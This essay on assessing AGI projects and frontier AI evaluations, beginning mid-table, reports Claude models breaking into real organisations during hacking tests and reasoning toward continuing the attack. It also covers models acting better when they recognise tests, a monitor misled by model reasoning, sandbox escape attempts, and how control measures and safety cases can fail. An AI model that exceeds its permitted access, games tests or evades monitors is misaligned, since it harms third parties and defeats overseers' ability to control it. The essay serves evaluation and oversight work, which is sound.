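| 2 points a month | 39 | 33 |
| 4 points a month | 31 | 19 |

If progress doubles in speed, as METR found it roughly had at Anthropic, a developer with a six-month schedule has to lower its threshold from 33 to 19 or test more often. A low threshold will produce more false alarms, but each one leads only to further tests and safeguards, which set a developer back far less than ending a project. The least certain number in the calculation is 60, the score at which danger begins. It is a guess, because nobody has tested a model that has the dangerous ability.

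### Ability and intention

Testers use capability evaluations to find the most harmful things a model can do when pushed, and propensity evaluations to observe what it tends to do when nobody pushes it. An assessor needs both, because a model that could hack a bank might never try, while a less capable one might do damage by acting recklessly. A single success proves that a model has an ability, but no number of well-behaved runs can prove that it will behave well in a situation nobody has tried.

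After OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, Anthropic searched the records of its own hacking evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that testers had told Claude models to break into fictional computer systems and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions said there was no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had left one open, and the models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

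The models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, so the incidents revealed little new about their abilities. Their intentions are harder to judge. In July, Anthropic's explanation, based on the models' written reasoning, was that they had mostly believed they were in a simulation. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic admitted that this evidence did not justify such strong claims.

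Anthropic's researchers reran Claude Mythos 5 from various points in the original record, changing the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but it largely continued the attack. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown the same computer output without the earlier history, were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue the task.

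Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, had behaved in much the same way, but apparently for different reasons. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. When researchers added hints that nobody had authorised it, the model attacked much less often. Better information might therefore have stopped Opus 4.7 but not Mythos 5, and an assessor could not have known this from the break-ins alone.

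### The statistics of rare failures

Suppose a model fails in a fraction f of runs, and each run is independent of the others. The probability of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − f)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5%:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n.

A model that completes 3,000 runs without a failure could still fail 0.1% of the time, or 1,000 times in a million uses. Lowering that upper limit to one failure in a million would take about three million runs without a failure.

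Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The three incidents involved six of these runs, four of them against the same organisation. The failure rate was therefore about 0.0043%, or one run in 23,500. The probability that a test of 1,000 similar runs would have included at least one such failure is

1 − (1 − 6/141,006)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 4.2%.

About 96% of such tests would have found no break-ins. A tester would have needed about 70,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

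This calculation wrongly treats the runs as independent. The four runs against the same organisation used the same faulty exercise, and if they count as a single event, the chance that 1,000 runs would include any incident falls to about 2%. An average over all the runs also hides how strongly the failures depended on the situation. Anthropic later simulated a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Anthropic thinks this figure is probably too high, because the program running the simulation actively tried to provoke bad behaviour. Even so, it suggests that the model often behaved this way in a situation that rarely arose. A hundred runs of such an exercise would have been more informative than 100,000 ordinary runs, but Anthropic had never tested one before the incidents.

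The formula also assumes that testers notice every failure. If they notice only half, 3,000 apparently clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of 0.2%. Anthropic's first search missed a set of records, and in August the company found a fourth incident among them, which brought the total to seven runs. It then searched about 481 million records of many kinds. An automatic filter selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to examine, and the search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

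That result is fairly reassuring, but a model used as an inspector can make mistakes too. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, which also relies on a Claude model, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when researchers tried it on the incident. Mythos 5's written reasoning had led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

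### Models that recognise tests

OpenAI wrote in December 2026 that each generation of its models had been better at recognising tests than the last, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The clues include invented data, inconsistent responses from software tools, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular reaction. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level within a few months.

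A model might behave well in a test and badly afterwards. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that found something like this. Claude Fable 5.2, which is Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, cheated on a task in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a test of behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work took only a couple of days and the comparison used a single artificial task, so the result is far from conclusive.

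OpenAI's researchers compared how well six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar cases of real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to have mattered most. They succeeded in 61% of the test runs in which they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but in only 23% of those in which they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. The researchers caution that the test cases only approximately matched the real ones.

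An assessor therefore can't correct for test recognition by marking every result down a little. Developers often don't report the size of the effect either. Anthropic found signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 43% of its audit records for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little indication of whether this made the model look better or worse than it is. METR's (2026) main disagreement with Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 was over the same issue. METR thought that test recognition might have weakened the alignment results, and it pointed out some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed.

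Capability tests underestimate models that do worse than they could, but the elicitation METR recommends probably helps, because a model given extra training on the task has to improve to earn its reward. Propensity tests are harder to fix. Developers can give a model the same task with and without hints that it is a test. They can also compare test results with records of real use, but by then the model is already in a position to do harm.

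### From weak systems to strong ones

Good behaviour in a prototype may be poor evidence of how a much stronger system will behave. A weak model may stay in its sandbox only because it doesn't know how to get out. A stronger one has more options, including some that its testers haven't thought of. In one test, Mythos 5 needed an account to publish its malicious software. The account required an email address, which seemed to require a phone number. Mythos 5 tried to find money for a number, failed, and eventually found an email provider that didn't require one. A model that gave up at the first obstacle would have looked better behaved.

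Training also changes from one model to the next, so even a clear trend can reverse. After the incidents, Anthropic tested eight models, listed here roughly from oldest to newest, in two simulated situations.

| Claude model | Severely harmful action in a hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox in other work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
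| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Nobody could have predicted Mythos 5's 82% from earlier models. Anthropic traces part of the problem to a decision late in development. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, and the training for one included exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. Employees found the version without them more usable, and its alignment scores were only slightly lower, within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic chose that version and now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake. Its tests at the time were not sensitive enough to show how much the choice mattered.

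Supporters of gradual scaling reply that developers learn from failures like these. If each model is only somewhat stronger than the last, a new kind of misbehaviour should first appear in a form that does limited damage, and developers can correct it before the next step. This resembles Goertzel's argument for building an AGI toddler, and Anthropic's experience gives it some support. Researchers trained an unfinished Mythos 5 on more of the exercises, and it then averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The final Mythos 5 averaged 4.1, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 scored below 2. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were also much less likely than Mythos 5 to do serious harm in the hacking exercise, though neither model's rate of harm was close to zero.

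But developers can learn from a failure only if they notice it. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents happened in January 2026, and the company didn't find it until August, after training several newer models. A few cases can also easily mislead developers. In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped its attack on its own when it realised the target was real. When researchers later reran that model from points in the record, it usually continued the attack.

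Gradual scaling works best against failures that have milder versions. Recklessness seems to be one, since Anthropic had described less serious cases of it in earlier models. But a system that deliberately behaved well until it was strong enough to resist correction would pass every test along the way, and the developer would have nothing to learn from. Anthropic found no sign in these incidents of goals beyond the assigned task. The evidence so far supports the optimists about recklessness, but it can't settle whether they are right about deception. A developer that relies on gradual scaling should at least keep the steps small and finish investigating one model before it trains the next.

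### Tests that cause harm

Testing a capable model can be dangerous, particularly because testers often switch off safeguards to measure what the model can do. In one of Anthropic's evaluations, Mythos 5's malicious software was available to the public for less than an hour, but 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get into the company's database. In another evaluation, a model scanned about 9,000 targets on the internet before it broke into one. When Anthropic contacted two of the three organisations in its July report, neither had noticed the intrusion.

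Other developers have had similar accidents. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that during security tests, Google's Gemini broke into three companies and Meta's Muse broke into one. The testing firm Irregular was involved in both the Meta and Anthropic cases, so one firm's mistake may affect several developers. METR (2026) found no evidence of such break-ins in an initial scan of its own evaluations.

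Anthropic has responded with monitors that halt a test when a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet. Developers could also check every connection before a test begins and tell the model exactly which systems it may attack. Cutting off the internet is safer still, but it makes the test less realistic. That could hide what a model would do with a real connection and make it easier for the model to recognise the test.

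## Judging the organisation that runs the project

Several failures in Anthropic's tests were management failures, such as the long delay in finding the earliest break-in. A different team might have done better with the same model, so an assessor also has to look at who runs a project and what rules they follow.

Public records are enough to answer some of these questions. American companies that sell shares to the public must disclose who controls their votes, and Anthropic has had to do so since it went public on 19 November 2026. Published policies and broken promises are also easy to find. It is much harder to learn whether a company's security works, or whether a safety researcher's objection has ever delayed anything.

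### Yudkowsky's six dimensions

Yudkowsky (2022), in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, describes what a good AGI project would look like. He wrote the essay in November 2017 in reply to an AI researcher's question and released it almost unchanged five years later. He gives each dimension at least three levels, though he admits he really cares only whether a project is adequate.

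| Dimension | Token | Improving | Adequate | Beyond adequate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Nobody who opposes alignment work holds power | A contract gives control of the technology to the staff who understand alignment, not the board | The whole board understands the danger and accepts that engineers may erase the system to stop its publication | No outside authority can undo the safety measures |
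| Research closure | Staff can keep a discovery unpublished, at some personal cost | A closed group keeps secrets with management's support | Everyone agrees with secrecy and sees only what they need | None given |
| Operational security | Strangers can't wander in | Encryption and confidentiality agreements | A major government couldn't quietly steal the system without unusual effort | Military-grade security |
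| Commitment to the common good | Vague talk of sharing the benefits | Leaders openly want a good future for everyone and would release a cancer cure | An explicit long-run plan to act on humanity's considered wishes, and great care to do no harm first | None given |
| Alignment mindset | Some leaders know that AI won't automatically obey them | Competent safety research; leaders expect some difficulty | An exceptional expert has the final technical say, and everyone expects alignment to be terribly hard | None given |
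| Resources | Enough money and talent to attract more | A year ahead on a goal it chooses | Two years ahead of everyone | One project that most good researchers join |

Most of Yudkowsky's reasons depend on one scenario. He expects a period of at least a year in which a project has an AGI but can't yet use it safely, even for the smallest task that would prevent others from building a dangerous one. During that period, anyone with the code could remove its safeguards, run it at full power and destroy the world.

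It matters who runs the project because those people could make it dangerous themselves. Yudkowsky worried about owners who expect AGI to be friendly automatically, or who want to give everyone a copy. An outsider can read a company's charter and find out who appoints the directors, but can't tell how those directors would behave once they had a valuable and frightening system.

Closure and security are meant to prevent leaks. Yudkowsky thinks that even if only the main ideas got out, a rival could build an unsafe version with a tenth of the labour. A reader of the essay pointed out that neither measure stops an employee from resigning and using the ideas elsewhere. Another suggested testing secrecy by offering an employee a bonus for getting confidential information out of a colleague in another section, then seeing whether the colleague reports it. A critic doesn't need access to any secrets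 to ask whether a company runs tests like this. Some of Yudkowsky's details, such as his guarded server room with no outside connection, are outdated now that training takes so many chips.

Commitment to the common good matters because Yudkowsky expects the first AGI to need constant supervision, and expects its operators to have to stop anyone else from building a more dangerous one. That would give them a veto over nearly everything people did with the technology afterwards. Operators with a narrow idea of whose interests count could make that idea permanent. This dimension is the hardest to check from outside, since almost every company says it wants to benefit humanity.

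Yudkowsky considers alignment mindset the hardest to achieve. He thinks some flaws will have no simple fix, so someone has to foresee them before they do damage. But leaders who lack this ability can't recognise it in others. In 2017 he concluded that a new project would essentially have to trust him or Nate Soares, with the researcher Paul Christiano as a possible third. That is not much help to an assessor who doesn't already share his opinion of those three. His demand that a project write down the assumptions its safety depends on, and keep checking whether they are true, is more useful because anyone can ask to see the list.

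Resources are on his list because safety work takes time, and only a project with a comfortable lead has time to spare. The leading American developers are only months apart, so none of them has a two-year lead. But a reckless group's resources are also a reason to stop its project, since money makes the group more likely to succeed.

He also argues that strengths elsewhere don't make up for a weakness on one dimension. If a company that screens its employees merges with one that doesn't, the combined company still has unscreened employees. This seems right for security and command, where an attacker needs only one way in.

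The standard is too high to distinguish one project from another. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, wrote in 2022 that no existing project was anywhere near adequate on all six dimensions. That may be a reason to stop all of them, but a critic of one developer has little answer if the developer replies that its rivals fall short too.

### Surveys and ratings

In a 2017 survey, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute found 45 AGI projects in 30 countries and classified them by type of institution, country, size, military connections, stated goals, work on safety, and whether they published their code. Most belonged to companies or universities and said they wanted to benefit humanity or advance knowledge. Most also showed no sign of working on safety. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum repeated the survey in 2020 and counted 72 active projects in 37 countries.

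These surveys are useful as history, and they show that a critic in 2017 would have had dozens of projects to worry about. But they relied on public information, so a project with no public statements about safety may have neglected it or may have worked on it without saying so. Size was not a reliable guide to danger either. The three largest projects in Baum's survey were DeepMind, OpenAI and the Human Brain Project, a European research programme that ended in 2023 without producing anything like AGI.

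The AI Safety Index, from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, covers fewer organisations in more depth. The institute's staff collect public evidence and send each company a questionnaire, and a panel of independent experts then grades the company in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and plans for controlling human-level AI. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers Z.ai and DeepSeek got a D, and Alibaba a D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to control human-level AI, the area that matters most here.

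Some of the evidence for these grades comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI wrote, in answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), that outside organisations had tested both early checkpoints and near-final versions of its o3 model. A grader can confirm that the tests took place, but can't easily tell whether the testers had enough time or could examine what they wanted. The Index is probably more reliable for identifying companies that do very little than for ranking the ones at the top.

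### Four questions for any project

A critic who has no panel of experts can still put four questions to a project about each serious risk:

1. How will you find out that the risk has grown?
2. At what level will you act?
3. What will you do then?
4. Who is responsible for doing it?

If the risk is that a model escapes from its sandbox, a good answer might be that alarms watch every outgoing connection, that one unexplained connection halts the run, and that a named head of security can halt it without asking the chief executive. "We monitor our systems closely and will take appropriate action" doesn't specify how an escape would be detected, what would halt the run, who could halt it, or what that person would gain or lose by doing so. Developers' published halting rules usually cover what halts a run and who can halt it. The incentives of the person responsible are easy to overlook, but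 if that person gets a bonus for finishing the run, the other answers provide little assurance.

### METR's review of Anthropic

Anthropic has given unusually detailed answers about the risk that AI might speed up AI research faster than anyone can keep it safe. In its August 2026 risk report, it told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2.

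Outsiders learned of the difference because METR had read both versions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for this risk. So although Anthropic had a measure and a threshold, an informed reader could still disagree with it about whether its models had crossed that threshold.

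METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to measure how much its model development had sped up. Their effort was equivalent to about two and a half people working full time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews and saw test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and staff numbers, and internal surveys. Some particularly sensitive topics were off limits. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

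The estimate that progress has doubled comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. An earlier estimate was about 1.7, and access to recent internal models raised it to 1.9, as thezvi explains. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Its staff guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

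The interviews and surveys supported the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That is consistent with overall progress doubling if the twelvefold gain applies to about 55% of the work and the rest takes as long as before. The employees may also have overestimated how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on a similar survey, partly because the sample was small and partly because METR's own research had shown that such answers can be poorly calibrated.

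The estimate has several other weaknesses:

- Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4.
- The index covers well-specified tasks that a computer can grade. Messier work may not have sped up as much.
- Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent figures look better by comparison. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, also mention disagreement within METR's team.

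The public can't settle these doubts, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR acknowledges that readers therefore have to rely on its judgement more than they should. Its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they just found what they were looking for. It seems safe to conclude that Anthropic's progress on measurable tasks has sped up, but the figure of 2 is a rough central guess.

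### Embedded evaluators

METR's visit had a fixed question and an end date. An embedded evaluator is an independent assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's, and would stay longer and examine more. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, argues for this arrangement in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It says that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the trouble began much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, which no test of the model can reveal. Apollo wants to do this work itself, but its argument is still sound.

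On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised to let such evaluators into Anthropic, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture does, which would give it a reason to soften its criticism of Anthropic.

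METR's appointment in October was more reassuring. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) confirms the access, and *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* (UA.News) gives the terms. The six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't block their reports. It can ask them to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legal advice and details of a model's architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. As written, these terms are much better than those for the separate review of AI acceleration.

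OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, and their access is narrower. They can't read the company's Slack messages and can talk only to certain employees, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | What employees say is unusable unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
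| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These are worthwhile studies by capable people, and Apollo will have a team of six there for four months. But nobody has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which is probably the best reason to have someone inside. OpenAI says that this is a first phase, that it has to balance access against security and confidentiality, and that the agreements fulfil its commitments under a White House accord. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed call the agreements a retreat from Altman's promise. The researchers are right on the terms published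 so far, though a broader second phase could change that.

thezvi thinks that neither company has given the full access it promised, partly because even a well-meaning developer has trade secrets to protect. Access alone wouldn't be enough either. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the arrangement may not amount to much if evaluators have too few resources or if their findings carry little weight in decisions. A critic should therefore ask what a developer has changed because of an evaluator's report.

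### A small project, assessed

A hypothetical company of 14 people says it is building AGI. It has $20 million, rents its chips from a cloud provider and adapts a model that anyone can download. The founder holds 70% of the votes and publishes the company's code every six months. One employee works on safety and reports to the founder. The company promises on its website to "pause if our system ever becomes dangerous".

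| Dimension | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Token | The founder takes alignment seriously but can overrule everyone |
| Closure | Below token | The company publishes its code by default |
| Security | Improving | Encryption and confidentiality agreements, but no screening of staff |
| Common good | Token | A general promise to share the benefits |
| Alignment mindset | Token | One safety researcher with no authority |
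| Resources | Below token | Far behind the leading developers |

The company does no better on the four questions. Its safety researcher runs some public tests before each release, but the company has not said at what level it would act or how long a pause would last, and the founder decides everything.

This AGI project is badly run but very unlikely to produce AGI. A critic might guess that it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of building AGI first and a 50% chance of causing disaster if it does, which makes the risk 1 in 20,000. Somebody else could put the chance of success at 1 in 10 million with about as much justification. Numbers this uncertain are a poor basis for demanding that the company close. A critic would do better to ask for measures the company could easily adopt, such as a written threshold, a second person who can halt a run, and a review before it publishes any code.

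The assessment changes if an investor offers the company $2 billion, because its chance of success might rise a hundredfold while the founder still decides everything. The right time to demand a pause is before the company spends that money on a large training run, and the pause should last until the company fixes the problems in the table.

### Cheap promises, secrecy and good management

Some evidence supports sceptics who say that a company's promises show only what it wants people to believe. In 2023, Anthropic promised that by the time its models required the safeguards it called ASL-3, it would have defined the next level, ASL-4. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without the detailed warning-sign tests for ASL-4 that it had promised. Anthropic replied that it had revised the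 policy in 2024 and that the new version included thresholds for ASL-4. The reply is accurate, but the revision shows that the company can rewrite a promise before keeping it becomes inconvenient.

Promises are still useful because they give critics something to hold a company to. They are better evidence when the company has to give something up to keep them. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced its six-week training delay, so although the delay looks expensive, investors apparently didn't think the company had given up much. Letting METR publish criticism without Anthropic's permission may be the bigger sacrifice, since Anthropic can't know in advance what METR will find.

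Secrecy is hard to interpret because both Yudkowsky's ideal project and a company with something to hide would publish almost nothing. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report by saying the missing evidence could show other developers how to go faster. He may well be right, but a careless company would give the same explanation.

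An assessor can learn more from whether a company lets inspectors publish without its approval than from whether it keeps its methods secret. Suppose that 90% of careful projects and 80% of careless ones keep their methods secret. Someone who starts at even odds should be only 53% confident that a secretive project is careful. If 60% of careful projects but 10% of careless ones let inspectors publish without approval, the same person should be 86% confident that a project allowing this is careful. These percentages are invented, but permission to publish is clearly the stronger evidence. Such inspections also have practical effects, as when METR revealed how Anthropic's two risk reports differed.

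Even a well-run project can be dangerous. Anthropic shared the top grade in the Safety Index, and its models later broke into real organisations. Safeguards may solve most of the problems with today's systems, as thezvi grants, but still not be enough for much more capable ones. Good management works well in aviation because engineers mostly understand why aircraft crash. Nobody yet knows how to align a system much more intelligent than its developers, and a company can have excellent security, honest directors and on-site inspectors without that knowledge.

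## Requiring proof of safety before the next stage

If the developer bears the burden of proof, it has to show that its next step is safe before taking it. Some other dangerous industries already work this way. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and British law has required one for offshore oil and gas installations since the 1990s.

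A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose an unacceptable risk, so someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. The paper calls for AI companies to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and it counts training as development.

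### A safety case for one training run

A claim is a statement that must be true for the step to be safe, such as "the model can't reach the internet during training". Evidence is anything that helps show whether the claim is true, such as test results or inspection records. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. A defeater is a reason to doubt any of these. A careful developer looks for defeaters before critics raise them.

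It is easy to leave the argument out of a safety case. Feakins and colleagues cite an AI safety case that gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, but no argument connecting the two. A model's failure at 50 hacking exercises would be evidence for that claim, but someone would still have to explain why a model that fails those exercises couldn't invent a different attack.

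Suppose a developer wants to start a three-week RL run on programming tasks. Its main claim is that the model is very unlikely to escape from its sandbox unnoticed during the run. The developer argues that three things would have to go wrong: the model learns to attempt an escape, an attempt succeeds, and the monitors miss it.

| Claim | Evidence | Chance that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Training won't teach the model to attempt an escape | Staff reviewed the tasks and removed those that rewarded cheating | 10%, a guess |
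| The sandbox will hold | Earlier models made 500 attempts to escape, and none succeeded | At most 0.6% per attempt |
| The monitors will notice an attempt | They caught 95 of 100 planted attempts | 5% per attempt |

Multiplying the three figures gives a risk of 3 in 100,000, and the developer asks for permission to start.

A critic would object that this calculation allows for only one attempt. An RL run gives a model a huge number of chances, and a model that had learned to attempt escapes would probably keep trying. If it made 1,000 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeded unnoticed would be

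1 − (1 − 0.006 × 0.05)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 26%.

With a 10% chance that the model ever learns to try, the risk is 2.6%, more than 800 times the developer's figure. The sandbox may be much better than this, but 500 failed attempts can't show that it is.

The developer could reply by promising to halt the run at the first alarm. Each attempt then ends in an alarm (95%), an unnoticed escape (0.03%) or an unnoticed failure, and the model tries again only after an unnoticed failure. The chance that an unnoticed escape comes before any alarm is about 0.03%. This brings the total risk back to roughly 3 in 100,000, so the safety case depends mostly on this simple halting rule.

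But the rule works only if the monitors can recognise the model's method. The critic should ask which five planted attempts the monitors missed. If all five used the same trick, a model that discovered it could use it 1,000 times without setting off an alarm, and would almost certainly escape a sandbox that fails 0.6% of the time.

The case has other defeaters. The model may become more capable during the run than the earlier models that attacked the sandbox. An engineer may change a network setting after the test, and a faulty setting let an OpenAI model onto the internet in September 2026. The case also doesn't cover theft of the weights. The developer could address some of these by pausing the run every few days to attack the sandbox with the latest checkpoint, and by adding a claim about theft.

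The developer can offer little support for the 10%, since nobody knows how to measure the chance that training will teach a model to attempt an escape. But the case doesn't depend heavily on that figure. Even if the model were certain to try, the risk with the halting rule would be about 3 in 10,000, provided the other two figures were right. This kind of case is reasonable while developers can still test the sandbox and monitors against something as capable as the model. Those tests will be harder to trust once the model is better at finding weaknesses than any person or system available to do the testing.

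### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI published guidelines on 29 September 2026 for making this kind of case before frontier RL runs. Their three parts (alignment training, containment and monitoring) roughly match the three claims in the example. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only RL training, not the use of finished models inside or outside the company.

For alignment training, OpenAI recommends hiding the model's written reasoning from the automated graders that reward the model. A model that earns rewards for innocent-looking reasoning may learn to conceal its plans, which would make the reasoning useless to monitors. OpenAI also wants developers to track how often a model recognises that it is being tested and to set the rates that would block further progress. To check containment, developers would attack every service the model could reach, such as a stored copy of web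 pages. For monitoring, OpenAI proposes alarms that call a member of staff and automatically pause the run. Developers would store the records where nobody can edit them.

According to thezvi, the guidelines also call for written dissents describing how the run might go wrong, and for approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. He would add the board and some technical staff to the approvers, so that the decision doesn't rest with one level of management.

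OpenAI doesn't claim to have met this standard. It calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity. A completed case therefore gives less assurance, and a developer that relies on one may start a run without having shown that it is safe.

thezvi thinks OpenAI's full list would be a large improvement and still wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced intelligence. He also wants developers to count an attempted escape as an incident even if the sandbox stops it. He is right about this, since the halting rule in the example depends on treating the first attempt as a reason to stop. Sean Heelan, a security researcher whom he quotes, objects to the starting point. In Heelan's view, OpenAI assumes that its RL must go ahead and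 then tries to minimise incidents, when it ought to guarantee that it won't interfere with other people's systems before it runs any RL. This is a dispute over the burden of proof, and a developer that only promises to try hard has not accepted the burden.

By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release. Teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the internet, break through security boundaries or contact agents the company has isolated them from. The company's Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board "may" examine the resulting decisions, so a critic should ask when they are required to do so.

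OpenAI has also become faster at stopping a run. Its new "Control Room" can halt model output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, IT之家 reports, but people may take much longer to give that order. In August, OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting suspicious activity, and staff then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they were expected to pause the work. That may be too slow, since the malicious software from Anthropic's test reached 15 real systems in less than an hour. Automatic pauses are therefore worth having, even if most turn out to be unnecessary.

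### What safety engineers think is missing

Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering and law, think AI researchers have borrowed the name "safety case" without much of the method. They mainly object that developers start work on the cases too late. Engineers consider an aircraft safe because of the decisions they made throughout its design, and test flights are only part of the evidence. An AI safety case written shortly before release mostly reports that testers found nothing wrong.

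In the paper's version, the safety case begins with the design and continues until the developer retires the system. The developer keeps a log of hazards, removes those it can and reduces the rest. For biological weapons, it might start by removing dangerous information from the pretraining data. It can't find all of this information in such a large dataset, so it trains the model to refuse harmful requests. That training is imperfect too, so the developer also teaches the model to reason about safety rules before answering. A "risk owner" then decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

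This criticism matters for stopping a project early. If a safety case begins with the design, developers have to justify the pretraining run before there are any weights to steal. OpenAI's September guidelines partly address it because they apply before release, but pretraining has already produced a capable model by the time RL begins.

A safety case can also turn into what engineers call "paper safety", a document people write to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded in 2009 that most of the people involved in its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. An AI company that has already bought the chips and promised investors a new model could easily make the same mistake.

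The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has criticised safety cases for their effect on how people reason, and thinks developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of evidence about risk, gathered throughout development. Their reply is reasonable, but it doesn't remove the temptation to gather evidence for only one side. One remedy is to pay a separate team to look for reasons the safety case could be wrong, and to publish the team's report alongside it.

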